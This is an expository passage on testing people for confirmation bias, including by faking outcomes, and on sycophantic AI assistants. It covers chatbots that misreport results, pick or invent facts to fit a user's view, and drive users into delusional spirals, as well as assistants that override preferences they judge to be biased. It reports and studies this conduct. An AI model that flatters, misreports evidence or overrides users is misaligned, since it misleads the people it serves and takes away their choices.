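In the unforced version, Nora chooses freely, but the intervention makes A fail whenever she picks it. An unbiased person soon switches to another option, while a biased person keeps choosing A.

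Biechy and colleagues compared the two versions in 20,000 simulated runs per setting. The tested option started at Beta(5,1) and its two competitors at Beta(2,4) and Beta(3,5).

| Target error | Accuracy reached | Rounds, forced | Rounds, unforced | Rounds the theorem guarantees, forced | Failures for an unbiased user, forced | Failures for an unbiased user, unforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
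| 50% | 75% | 5.2 | 6.4 | 105 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| 20% | 90% | 11.2 | 16.6 | 180 | 11.2 | 8.1 |
| 10% | 95% | 16.1 | 27.0 | 260 | 16.1 | 9.6 |

The accuracy is better than the target suggests because the target limits the sum of the error rates for the two types of user. The guarantee of 260 rounds is far above the 16 that the forced test needed because the proof allows a generous margin for each of the five events separately.

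At the 10% target, the unforced version takes longer but causes 40% fewer failures for unbiased users, because they stop picking the option. Biased users keep picking it, so they experience close to 27 failures instead of 16.

In the unforced version, one departure from A doesn't show that a person is unbiased, because Thompson samplers explore. With the beliefs in this simulation, even someone who misread every failure would have about a one-in-seven chance of trying another option at some point. The proof for the unforced version covers only unbroken runs on A, so it can't guarantee the 10% target here. The observer has to use more of the record to reach that target, such as how often the person returns to A.

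These numbers also depend on the simulated users being very severely biased. With C = 0.01, they recognised at most 1% of failures at any level of confidence. That is almost a static distortion, so the test would give nearly the same result for someone who misread 99% of failures whatever she believed. By comparison, even the more biased half of participants in the 2017 learning experiment with full feedback still learned from disconfirming news about a sixth as fast as from confirming news, and habit may explain part of that difference.

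### Weaker and static distortions

A larger C means a weaker bias near certainty. At C = 3, the forced test reached the 10% target in 18.0 rounds and the unforced test in 33.9. At C = 4, the forced test took 23.7 rounds, but the unforced test had not reached the target after 600.

The two people hardly differ at the start. At Beta(5,1), the person with C = 3 recognises 8% of failures and the person with C = 4 recognises 11%. But in an endless block of failures, the person with C = 4 has a 52% chance of recognising at least one. Each failure she recognises lowers her confidence, which makes the next one easier to recognise. If she then leaves A, she sees no more failures in the unforced test and the observer learns little more about her, whereas the forced test continues.

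The distortion that Biechy and colleagues fitted to the language model Qwen3-4B is much weaker still, with C = 36, p = 1.17 and γ = 0.15. A person who starts with β = 1 would need to perceive more than 10²⁴ successes in a row to meet the theorem's condition. At Beta(5,1), a user with this distortion misreads only 12.5% of failures, and fewer as her confidence falls. After 16 forced failures, she expects A to succeed 28% of the time on average, compared with 23% for an unbiased user, and both would usually leave. The fitted curve understates the model's misreporting, which reached 35% of failures at its highest. But even a user who misread failures at that rate throughout would end up expecting A to succeed about 48% of the time, well below her starting estimate. This is the only distortion that anyone has fitted to a system not built to have it, and it lies far outside the range in which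 the test works well.

Some static distortions cannot be detected from a person's choices, even when the observer forces failures. Suppose Nora is a pessimist who reads 40% of A's successes as failures but reads every failure correctly, so u = 0.6 and v = 0. If A is right on 80% of days, she perceives successes on 48% of days, as would an unbiased person whose app is right on 48% of days. Both people also see a failure when the observer forces one, so they are equally likely to make any given sequence of choices, however often the observer intervenes this way.

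Forced successes would reveal Nora's bias, because she would perceive a success only 60% of the time, while the unbiased person would perceive one every time. The reasoning is the same as for the zero-reward test, although Biechy and colleagues do not analyse forced successes. Forced failures also distinguish the two people when v is above zero, but how many the observer needs is an open question.

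### A language model as the observer

Biechy and colleagues also gave Qwen3-4B the choices and a record of the interventions, and asked it which simulated users were biased. From choices alone, its accuracy had been no better than chance. With the interventions included, its accuracy levelled off at 0.68 in the forced test and 0.55 in the unforced test, given up to 256 rounds.

The model's confidence scores contained more information than its verdicts. The usual measure of how well such scores rank users is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen biased user gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unbiased one. It peaked at 0.92 in the forced test, after 50 rounds, and at 0.77 in the unforced test. A model can rank users well and still classify them badly. If every biased user scored 0.4 and every unbiased user scored 0.2, the ranking would be perfect, but a cut-off of 0.5 would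 classify everyone as unbiased.

A better cut-off might close much of the gap, but to choose one, the observer needs examples of users whose type it already knows, which are available only in simulations. In the forced test, a simple rule that checks whether the user picks A again is 95% accurate after 16 rounds, which is better than the model did. Qwen3-4B is a small model, so its results don't show what the strongest current models would do.

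### Detecting a bias with honest signals

The observer can design the evidence without falsifying any outcomes. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Detection via Signaling*, consider a person whose belief gets stuck somewhere between her prior and the correct Bayesian posterior:

belief after the evidence = w × prior + (1 − w) × Bayesian posterior

The parameter w measures how strongly a person sticks to her prior belief when she sees new evidence. At w = 0 she updates as a Bayesian would, and at w = 1 her belief doesn't change. The observer knows her prior, what she stands to gain or lose, and the truth about each case. The observer announces a rule for sending her signals, follows it, and watches what she does.

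Suppose it rains on 20% of days and Nora takes an umbrella only if she thinks rain is more likely than not. An observer who knows the day's weather wants to find out whether w, the weight she gives her prior belief, is above or below 0.5. It tells her that it will send an alert on every rainy day and on one dry day in sixteen. Alerts then come on 25% of days, and it rains on 80% of those. After an alert, a Bayesian is 80% sure of rain. Someone with w = 0.5 is only 50% sure (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 80%), which leaves her undecided. If Nora takes the umbrella after an alert, her w is at most 0.5, and if she leaves it at home, her w is at least 0.5.

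The observer therefore needs only one choice after an alert to answer the question, and an alert takes four days to arrive on average. Chen and colleagues prove that no other scheme is faster in a case like this, even one that adapts to what she does. The observer can repeat the test with other thresholds, halving the range of possible values of w each time.

In this example, no signal can test a threshold above 0.625. Even if the observer told Nora outright that it would rain, she would be only 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 100% = 44% sure if her w were 0.7, and would leave the umbrella at home. If the umbrella were lighter and she took it whenever the chance of rain was above 30%, the observer could test thresholds up to 0.875.

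With more than two possible actions, every signal can be informative. Suppose the chance of rain is 50%. Nora takes an umbrella if she is more than 70% sure of rain, a sun hat if she is less than 30% sure, and a light coat otherwise. The observer sends one of two signals, which would make a Bayesian either 90% or 10% sure of rain. Someone with w = 0.5 would move only halfway, to 70% or 30%. These are the thresholds at which Nora's choice changes, so her choice after the first signal always shows whether her w is above or below 0.5. Chen and colleagues characterise more generally when one signal is enough, when the observer has to wait for a useful one, and when no scheme works.

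The method assumes that Nora always takes the action she thinks best. If she sometimes forgets her umbrella, the observer has to repeat the test. The observer also needs to know her prior. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the test becomes impossible when people's priors and goals are both unknown, because people of different types could consistently respond in opposite ways.

The larger limitation is that w measures resistance to all evidence, welcome or not, so a high value need not mean confirmation bias. The scale also leaves out people who overreact to evidence. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), a reanalysis of earlier experiments, classified 29% of one group of subjects as giving too much weight to the prior, 50% as giving too much weight to new evidence and 21% as roughly Bayesian. The signalling test would put the 50% who overreacted in the same category as the Bayesians.

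### Experiments with people

Biechy and colleagues ran their test only on simulated users. In the closest human experiments, two options' chances of winning suddenly swap. Habit alone can make people slow to leave the option that has become worse, so it could also produce a false positive in the zero-reward test.

People may also respond differently when someone else makes the choice. The learning bias did not appear in the earlier experiments when choices were imposed. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* similarly found that biased search affected later choices only when people could decide what to look at. Forcing Nora to use A might therefore remove the bias that the observer wants to detect. The unforced version avoids this problem but fails for weaker biases, which are more realistic.

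*The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that induced a preference without faking any results. People drew balls from two bags with identical contents. For the first 16 draws, the computer picked one bag 12 times and the other 4 times, and each bag showed its colours in their true proportions. The researchers expected people to associate the bag they saw more often with the more common colour. People then chose freely. When people were trying to avoid losses, both their choices and their estimates of the chances showed signs of a lasting preference. The preference didn't last when they were trying to win money.

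People can have such a preference without misreading anything, because they learn nothing more about a bag they avoid. The zero-reward test is better in this respect because it shows people failures from the option they favour.

Another approach is to give people signals that carry no information. If an alert is equally likely on rainy and dry days, a Bayesian ignores it, so any change of belief in response is an error. In *Fooling Yourself* (2026), participants who received the problem as a story changed their beliefs after these signals more often than those who received it as draws from an urn. More of them also seemed to follow a rule of returning to 50%. Returning to 50% clearly departs from Bayes' rule, but it isn't confirmation bias, because it moves people away from what they believed.

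Uninformative cues can also test whether expectations reinforce themselves. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* points out that the effect of a false cue about pain should fade as people experience the actual pain. But if the cue changes how much a stimulus seems to hurt, and people also learn less from experiences that contradict the cue, the effect can persist or even grow. This resembles belief-dependent distortion, except that it involves a sensation instead of a forecast.

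In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), the experimenter tests for wishful thinking by varying how much participants earn if a particular state is true, while keeping the evidence the same. A Bayesian's beliefs should not change, so a shift towards the state that pays more would be evidence of motivated reasoning. The design also separates participants' goals from their beliefs, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and asks for the beliefs directly.

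An assistant can supply the contrary evidence. In the *What's the Difference?* (2026) experiment, people diagnose a described illness, hear an AI confirm or contradict them, and then answer again. One hypothesis is that they will change their diagnosis more often after a contradiction, but so would a Bayesian who trusted the AI at all. To detect a bias, the observer would also need to know how reliable people thought the AI was, and then check whether they revised their beliefs too little after a contradiction or too much after a confirmation.

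Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose a task that would separate confirmation bias from habit without faking anything. Two of its four options pay 2 points on average, and the other two pay 1. Within each pair, one option's payments vary more. People first choose repeatedly between a better and a worse option, and see both results each time. They then choose between the two better options, and between the two worse ones, without seeing any results.

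During training, people mostly choose the two better options. If they give extra weight to good news about what they choose, the more variable of the better options will seem best, because its high payments are higher. If they give extra weight to bad news about what they reject, the more variable of the two worse options will seem worst. Confirmation bias therefore predicts that people will prefer the more variable option in the better pair and the less variable option in the worse pair. Someone who likes risk would prefer the more variable option in both pairs. Habit predicts no preference in either pair, because people will have chosen its two options about equally often.

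A Bayesian whose learning slows with experience should also have no preference, since she gives good and bad news the same weight. The task might therefore address both Godara's objection and the one about habit. Godara's own proposed test with a new option does not fully address both. So far, Vidal-Perez and colleagues have only simulated the task.

### Deception, consent and the cost of failures

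The zero-reward test deceives people and causes failures that are real to them, such as Nora getting wet. Biechy and colleagues write that fabricating outcomes "should be strictly prohibited", and that safe evaluations need consent, low stakes and counter-evidence that people can verify. By these standards, an assistant should not run their test on its users.

Consent also causes a problem for the test, because it can make an unbiased person look biased. Suppose Nora thinks A is equally likely to be a good app that fails on 10% of days or a poor one that fails on 60%. After one genuine failure, she should be 14% sure that A is good. If she has agreed to a study in which the observer fakes a failure on half of all mornings, the same failure should leave her 41% sure. The more she knows about the test, the less she should react to a failure, and the more biased she will look even if she isn't.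 She could instead agree to a study that might include misleading results, without knowing when they will come, and hear the details afterwards, but even that gives her a reason to discount failures.

She may become suspicious without anyone telling her. An unbiased person who starts at Beta(5,1) would give 16 failures in a row a probability of about one in 20,000. Such a person could sensibly suspect that the app was temporarily broken and keep opening it to see whether it had recovered. Thompson sampling with fixed success rates assumes that the app's reliability never changes, so the test would count this checking as bias, along with loyalty to the app or a liking for its maps. Biechy and colleagues call for randomised controls to separate changes of belief from fatigue, annoyance and distrust.

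Many users would quit before reaching 16 consecutive failures. The paper's discussion concludes that this many would be far too disruptive in real use, although one of its headings calls testing "cheap". It proposes adapting the test to each user and stopping when the observer would learn too little from the next failure to justify the disruption. Stopping early reduces accuracy, and at about five failures the simulated observer was right only 75% of the time.

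Even a test that is 95% accurate would produce many false alarms if few users are biased. Suppose one user in ten is biased and the test misclassifies 5% of each group. Out of 1,000 users, it correctly flags 95 biased ones and wrongly flags 45 unbiased ones, so about a third of the people it flags have no bias. If the assistant then discounted what those unbiased people said they wanted, it would be overriding sound judgments.

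The observer could learn much of this by asking Nora each evening whether A's forecast had been right, then comparing her answers with the public weather record. If A is right on 80% of days, its forecast will be wrong on about 18 of 90 days. Someone who misreads half of those failures would report about nine as successes. If Nora reports the failures accurately and still opens A every morning, misreading doesn't explain her choice, and the observer can ask her what she likes about the app.

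Checking Nora's account against a record also reduces the risk of sycophancy. But the method needs outcome data, which exist for the weather but not for many of the decisions people discuss with an assistant. Asking might also change the answer, since a person who expects the question may look at the sky more carefully, which would be an improvement for Nora.

### From detection to correction

Finding a bias doesn't remove it, and the zero-reward test can make it worse. A biased user who misreads all 16 forced failures goes from expecting 83% success to expecting 95%. An unbiased user drops from 83% to 23%, even if A is an excellent app. If nobody told her that the failures were fake, she would need 80 correct forecasts in a row to get back to 83%, and she would rarely open A to see them. So anyone who runs the test has to tell people afterwards which results were fake. The unbiased user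 can then subtract them, but the biased user first has to accept that mornings she remembers as successes were failures.

Genuine counter-evidence avoids this harm but is less decisive. Suppose A is right on half the days. Then 16 failures take about 32 mornings and come with about 16 successes. An unbiased user who starts at Beta(5,1) ends up expecting A to be right 55% of the time, while one who misreads every failure as a success expects 97%. If both think the other apps are right only a third of the time, both will usually stay with A, so the observer learns little from their choices.

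Showing them app B's record as well would help. Suppose B was right on 24 of the last 30 days. A user who had no opinion of B and believes the record should expect B to be right 78% of the time. That is enough to make the unbiased user switch, but not the biased one. Unlike a faked failure, showing the record also leaves the unbiased user with a better app. If B's record is worse than A's, the observer learns that Nora's loyalty to A may not need correcting.

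## Sycophantic assistants and the source of a bias

An assistant that shows Nora app B's record lets her compare the two apps. But an assistant whose training rewarded it for pleasing people may show her whatever supports her opinion of A. If she then stays with A through bad weeks, an observer has to ask whether the bias came from her or from the assistant.

### What counts as sycophancy

Siding with a user is sycophantic only when it makes the assistant's answer less accurate. Courtesy doesn't do this. If Nora says she trusts A, the assistant can reply that many people do and still tell her that B was right more often last month. Deferring to a user's taste doesn't either, because if Nora prefers A's maps, there is no fact for the assistant to get wrong.

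An assistant can also reasonably treat what a user says as evidence. Suppose it has no idea which app is better, and people in Nora's position pick the better one 60% of the time. When Nora says she trusts A, the assistant should become 60% sure that A is better. If it becomes 90% sure, the other 30 points are sycophancy. It is also sycophantic if it stays 60% sure but tells her that A is clearly better. An observer who sees only that the assistant's answer changed after Nora gave her opinion can't tell how much of the change was justified.

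### Does training on approval serve a bias?

The argument that connects sycophancy to the problem of inferring biases has three steps:

1. Developers train assistants on people's approval and choices.
2. Approval and choices may reflect a bias.
3. An assistant that cannot tell a bias from a preference will serve the bias.

Developers train assistants on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, credit Sharma and colleagues' 2023 paper *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* with the early findings that models changed their answers when users disagreed and that agreeing with users earned higher ratings.

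Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard messages to 54 models from eight companies. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. Every model gave, on average, more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. This tendency showed no significant upward trend among models released since 2024, though the comparison doesn't include models released after May 2026.

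The evidence is mixed on whether people prefer more agreement. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people rated an especially sycophantic chatbot lower than an ordinary one, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment. Batista and Griffiths cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which people rated sycophantic answers as better. Both results could be right if people like some agreement but dislike too much. Training on approval may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a request for help as a request to verify the user's idea.

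Raters' approval can reward agreement even when the raters are unbiased. Suppose each rater is 80% sure of her view and well calibrated, so that raters this confident are right 80% of the time. Each approves the answer she thinks is more likely to be true. An assistant that always tells the truth then wins approval 80% of the time, while one that always agrees with the rater wins it every time. Training on these ratings therefore favours agreement over truth. Having raters check the facts before rating would remove this advantage.

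An assistant that learns from a user's choices may serve her bias, depending on the bias. Under the static distortion in Biechy and colleagues' theorem, she still settles on the best option unless the distortion reverses the order of the options, so an assistant that copies her usually recommends the right app. Copying a user in the confirmation trap is worse. If app A is right on 50% of days and app B on 80%, a user who is recommended A instead of B gets 30 fewer correct forecasts every hundred mornings. However, nobody has proved that the trap can't be detected from choices, and an assistant could look up how accurate the apps are. The third step therefore holds for some biases, and mainly for assistants that learn from choices alone.

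An assistant is more likely to mistake a bias for a preference if it assumes that people choose rationally. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked five language models to predict people's choices between thousands of pairs of gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average, compared with 0.48 for people's real choices.

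Liu and colleagues also showed the models which set of objects a person had chosen and asked what that person liked. GPT-4o's answers correlated with people's answers at 0.97. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, so a person who checks an assistant's interpretation of Nora's log may make the same mistake.

The average payout is a narrow standard of rationality, because someone who dislikes risk can sensibly refuse a gamble that pays more on average. The models also date from 2024, and later ones may predict people better. But greater capability alone may not solve the problem, because the more capable models in this study generally predicted more rational choices. The correlation with the average payout was 0.57 for the smallest model, Llama-3-8B.

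### When the assistant supplies the bias

Suppose Nora now works in a windowless office and asks her assistant each evening whether A's forecast came true. She reads its answers correctly and believes them. If the assistant reports some failures as successes, it changes her evidence exactly as a misperception would.

Suppose the assistant reports a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v. If A's true success rate is θ, Nora hears of a success at the rate uθ + v(1 − θ). This is the effective rate in Biechy and colleagues' theorem, where u and v described the user's own perception. Their proof depends only on what the user takes each result to be, so it doesn't matter whether the distortion happens before or after the result reaches her, though they don't draw this conclusion themselves.

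| Who distorts the results | A's true success rate | Failures the assistant reports as successes | Reported failures Nora reads as successes | Success rate Nora perceives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | None | None | 80% |
| Nora | 50% | None | 60% | 80% |
| The assistant | 50% | 60% | None | 80% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 20% | 80% |

Every log of choices has the same probability in all four rows if Nora's prior, her choice rule and the rate at which she perceives B's results are the same in each. With flat beliefs about both apps, the log "A, A" has probability 0.30 in every row. If the assistant hides a share a of the failures and Nora misreads a share n of the rest, the observer could at best work out the total share hidden or misread, 1 − (1 − a)(1 − n). That total is 60% here, and the last row is one of infinitely many ways to divide it between the assistant and Nora.

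The same argument applies to belief-dependent distortion if the assistant knows how confident Nora is, perhaps because she tells it. The assistant can then misreport failures more often as she becomes more confident, with the same probabilities as in Biechy and colleagues' definition. If Nora reasons perfectly but relies on this assistant, she has the same 24% chance of never leaving A as the biased Nora in the earlier confirmation trap example. If the assistant has to guess her confidence from her choices, the match is only approximate.

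An observer who forces failures can tell whether a bias comes from Nora or her assistant only by intervening in the right place. If the observer makes A's forecasts wrong and the assistant still reports them as right, Nora will keep using A and seem biased even if she isn't. If the observer instead replaces the assistant's report with an accurate report of failure, her response depends only on how she reads it.

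The simplest way to separate the two explanations is to compare the assistant's messages with the public weather record. If A is wrong on 45 of 90 days, the assistant in the third row reports about 27 of those failures as successes, which the comparison would reveal.

The observer could also compare Nora's choices with and without the assistant, but her earlier beliefs would persist. After 90 evenings with 72 reported successes, she expects A to be right 79% of the time. If she then gets 30 accurate reports, half of them of failures, her estimate falls only to 72%. An observer who saw her stay with A during those 30 days might wrongly conclude that the bias was hers. Randomly assigning people an assistant or none before they form an opinion would be better, though it would show only the assistant's average effect and wouldn't identify the source of one person's bias.

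### Testing the assistant without ground truth

Many questions have no equivalent of the weather record. But an observer can ask an assistant the same question many times, changing only the user's stated opinion, with the assistant having no memory of the earlier times. This isn't possible with Nora because she remembers the last question.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, measure sycophancy without knowing the right answer. They ask a language model how likely an outcome is before and after some evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. Bayes' rule then gives the belief the model should hold after the evidence, according to its own answers.

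Suppose the question is whether a negotiation will end in a deal. The model gives a deal a 30% chance. It then learns that the seller has a deadline, which it considers 60% likely if there will be a deal and 20% likely if there won't. Its belief should therefore rise to 0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 56%. The observer asks for its actual belief in three ways, here with invented answers:

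| What the prompt contains | The model's answer | Log odds | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence | 50% | 0.00 | 6 points too low |
| The evidence, and someone else predicts a deal | 58% | 0.32 | 2 points too high |
| The evidence, and the user predicts a deal | 70% | 0.85 | 14 points too high |

Atwell and colleagues' first metric is the change in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a deal to the probability of no deal. Someone else's prediction raises the log odds by 0.32, and attributing the same prediction to the user adds another 0.53. Comparing the two increases allows for the possibility that an opinion is useful evidence whoever holds it. Their second metric is the change in error, which measures how far the opinion moves the model from its own Bayesian answer.

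They applied these metrics to several models on three tasks: forecasting how conversations end, judging whether actions are moral, and judging whether actions are culturally acceptable. They found clear signs of sycophancy. Its effect on the error depended on how far the model already moved its beliefs in response to evidence. Among models that moved them too far, sycophancy significantly increased the error in most cases. In a model that moves them too little, sycophancy can reduce the error by accident, as the other person's opinion does in the table.

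Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned models on the Bayesian answers, and also trained them to prefer whichever of two answers was closer to the Bayesian one. Both methods reduced sycophancy and error, and neither required anyone to supply the right answers. But a model can be consistent and wrong, for example if it badly misjudges how often sellers with deadlines make deals.

The comparison between the user and someone else is also imperfect. A user who asks about her own negotiation may know things that a stranger doesn't, so it can be rational to give her opinion more weight. Atwell and colleagues expect that mentioning only one outside opinion hints at what the user thinks. Subtracting the effect of that opinion may therefore also remove some sycophancy. The Bayesian answer has a related weakness. It accounts for the evidence but not the user's opinion, so a model that sensibly learned from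 that opinion would seem to make an error.

### An assistant that selects the evidence

An assistant can strengthen a false belief without misreporting anything if it chooses examples to fit what the user thinks. Batista and Griffiths analyse a user who updates by Bayes' rule and assumes the examples are an unbiased sample.

Suppose Nora is 60% sure that A is the better app. As in the earlier example, a review recommends A 80% of the time if A is better and 30% of the time if B is. She names one of the apps to a chatbot, choosing A with probability 60%, and the chatbot's review recommends A as often as it would if the app she named were better. The chance that the review recommends A is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 60%. Her belief that A is better then rises to 80% if the review recommends A and falls to 30% if it recommends B.

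| Source of the review | Her average belief in A if A is better | Her average belief in A if B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reviewer | 70% | 45% |
| Sycophantic chatbot | 60% | 60% |

The honest reviewer moves Nora towards the truth on average, while the chatbot leaves her average belief where it started. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds for any set of hypotheses and any number of rounds. Individual users still become more certain. If Nora continues long enough, she has a 60% chance of becoming almost certain of A and a 40% chance of becoming almost certain of B, regardless of which is better.

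As in the Pólya's urn example, what Nora sees matches her expectations exactly, so a test of the martingale property would not detect a problem. The match depends on her naming each app as often as her beliefs suggest. If she always names the app she favours, her average belief in A rises to 70% after one review even if B is better, and the test could detect the change.

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people, using a version of Wason's task. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6, proposed a rule, and said how confident they were. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence that fitted the true rule, "all three numbers are even". Each participant proposed a rule three times in all. Batista and Griffiths randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the chatbot, four of which appear in the table.

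| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Without instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sequences were five times as likely to find the rule as those who used the chatbot without special instructions. In the fifth version, the chatbot had instructions to flatter people but none about choosing sequences, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. The flattery may therefore matter less than the choice of evidence.

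The fivefold difference is too large to be chance, but it comes from an exploratory comparison. The planned comparison between sequences that fitted the participant's rule and sequences that contradicted it found no significant difference in discovery. More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the group whose sequences fitted their rule. If that 16% are missing from the random group's result and would all have failed to find the rule, the true discovery rate would be about 25%, still four times that of the ordinary chatbot.

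Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the ordinary chatbot was statistically equivalent to the one that chose sequences to fit people's rules. For discovery rates, their equivalence test allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, which is a generous margin when the rates are 5.9% and 8.4%. Even the group that saw contradictory sequences had a rate only 8.2 points higher than the ordinary chatbot's group, a difference smaller than that margin.

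An observer who saw only what participants said would find that many grew more confident in a wrong rule, and might attribute this to confirmation bias. Random assignment shows that the chatbot caused the difference between the groups, though participants may also have been biased, and their own preference for confirming examples may have added to the effect.

### Delusional spirals in ideal users

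Journalists and support groups have described people who became convinced of outlandish ideas during long conversations with chatbots. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) ask whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly.

In their model, a user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which they are, and starts out 50% confident that they are. In each round, she states a view drawn at random according to her current beliefs. The chatbot sees two new facts, each pointing to the truth with probability 3/5, and tells her about one. With probability π, it is sycophantic and says whatever best supports the view she stated, inventing a fact if necessary. Otherwise, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. The user believes the chatbot is never sycophantic and updates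 her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Each report multiplies or divides her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, so twelve more reports of danger than of safety make her over 99% sure that they are. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. Spirals were very rare when the chatbot was never sycophantic, significantly more common at π = 0.1, and occurred in half of all conversations when the chatbot was always sycophantic.

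A chatbot that is sycophantic in a share π of its replies has almost the same effect on an unbiased user as if she misread that share of contrary signals, which is the bias in Rabin and Schrag's model. Once the user is nearly certain that vaccines are dangerous, she nearly always says so, and the chance that the next report supports her is 0.4(1 − π) + π, or 0.4 + 0.6π. In Rabin and Schrag's model, a teacher who favours the wrong pupil and whose signals are right 60% of the time reads the next signal as supporting his view with probability 0.4 + 0.6q, where q is the share of contrary signals he misreads. In both cases, confidence in the error tends to grow once the share exceeds one sixth.

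Chandra and colleagues then restricted the chatbot to true facts. This made spirals rarer but did not eliminate them, because at least one of the two facts points to danger 64% of the time. Someone who is nearly certain of danger now hears support for it with probability 0.4 + 0.24π, so her confidence tends to grow only if π is above about 0.42. At lower values, a chance run of facts pointing to danger can still raise her confidence past 99%.

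They also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates π as she talks to it. She was much less likely to spiral, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5 she was still significantly more likely to do so than with an impartial chatbot. At higher values, she noticed the sycophancy and stopped trusting the chatbot. This user spiraled more often with a chatbot restricted to true facts than with one that could make facts up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is harder to detect when the chatbot only selects which true facts to share.

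These results show that a spiral can happen without a biased user, but not how often real spirals do. The simulated user's only source is the chatbot, whereas a real user can also ask a doctor. Chandra and colleagues suggest that π is 50% to 70% in current models, based on a study by Fanous and colleagues. According to Batista and Griffiths' summary of that study, models were sycophantic in 58% of cases but changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 15%. The 58% figure may therefore overstate how often a chatbot gives up a correct answer to agree with someone.

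### Choices with and without an assistant

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment measured how sycophantic advice affects real choices. Each of 1,510 people faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and how to update a belief. For each one, they said which way they were leaning and then made a final choice. Before some of the final choices, they talked for up to four minutes to an ordinary chatbot or an especially sycophantic one, and before the rest they had no conversation.

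The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of its arguments favouring the side the person leaned towards, but it brought people's choices closer together. Without a chatbot, the final choices of people who leaned in opposite directions differed by 1.03 standard deviations on average. A conversation with the ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the gap to grow.

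With the especially sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the arguments favoured the person's leaning. The gap was only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without a chatbot, which could easily be chance. The effects of the two chatbots differed significantly, so sycophancy affected choices, and at this level it roughly cancelled the moderating effect of the advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even a sycophantic chatbot provides useful information. More than a third of the ordinary chatbot's arguments went against the person's leaning, and the person may not have thought of these arguments. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. In Batista and Griffiths' experiment, by contrast, people had to learn from a few examples, and an ordinary chatbot could leave out the ones that contradicted their rule.

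The experiment doesn't rule out spirals, which people describe as developing over days or weeks. It also had few questions on which people's identity was at stake. A smaller gap isn't always an improvement, because where the right choice depends on what a person wants, the chatbot may have talked some people out of sincere but unusual preferences. People became more certain that they had chosen well, but this is poor evidence that they had, since the especially sycophantic chatbot increased certainty more than the ordinary one while apparently doing less to reduce errors.

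### When a preference looks like a bias

An assistant that tries hard to avoid sycophancy may dismiss a sincere preference as a bias. In the earlier umbrella example, Nora's dislike of getting wet made the less accurate app the better one for her. An assistant that switched her to the more accurate app to correct her supposed bias would cause her an extra 30 units of annoyance every 100 days.

Which mistake is worse depends on how likely each one is and how much harm it does. The test in the earlier example flagged 140 users, of whom 95 were biased and 45 were not. Suppose overriding a biased user's choice fixes the problem completely. Overriding all 140 then does more good than harm only if overriding an unbiased user is less than 2.1 times as harmful as leaving a biased user alone. That may be true of weather apps, but it is much less likely for a choice of doctor or career, where people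 often have reasons that don't appear in any log.

Contradicting users on purpose is a poor alternative to sycophancy. If an assistant always disagrees with Nora about which app is better, its answer depends only on her opinion, so it tells her no more than one that always agrees. In the rule-discovery experiment, people who saw random sequences found the rule twice as often as those whose chatbot tried to contradict them.

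A developer could instead have the assistant gather its evidence before it sees the user's opinion. This would prevent the opinion from influencing which facts it selects, which can happen even when a chatbot says only true things. The assistant could still use the opinion afterwards, as evidence or to learn what the user cares about. But this change alone would not be enough, because the assistant would also have to report findings the user won't like.

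The assistant can also separate questions of fact from questions about what Nora wants. It can tell her that A was right on 15 of the last 30 days and B on 24, then ask what matters to her in a weather app. If she says she likes A's maps, it has no reason to object. If she says A is nearly always right, it can point to the 15 days A was wrong, without deciding whether she is biased, and leave the choice of app to her. She may explain those failures away, but if she really prefers A for a reason she didn't mention, she can keep using it and is no worse off.
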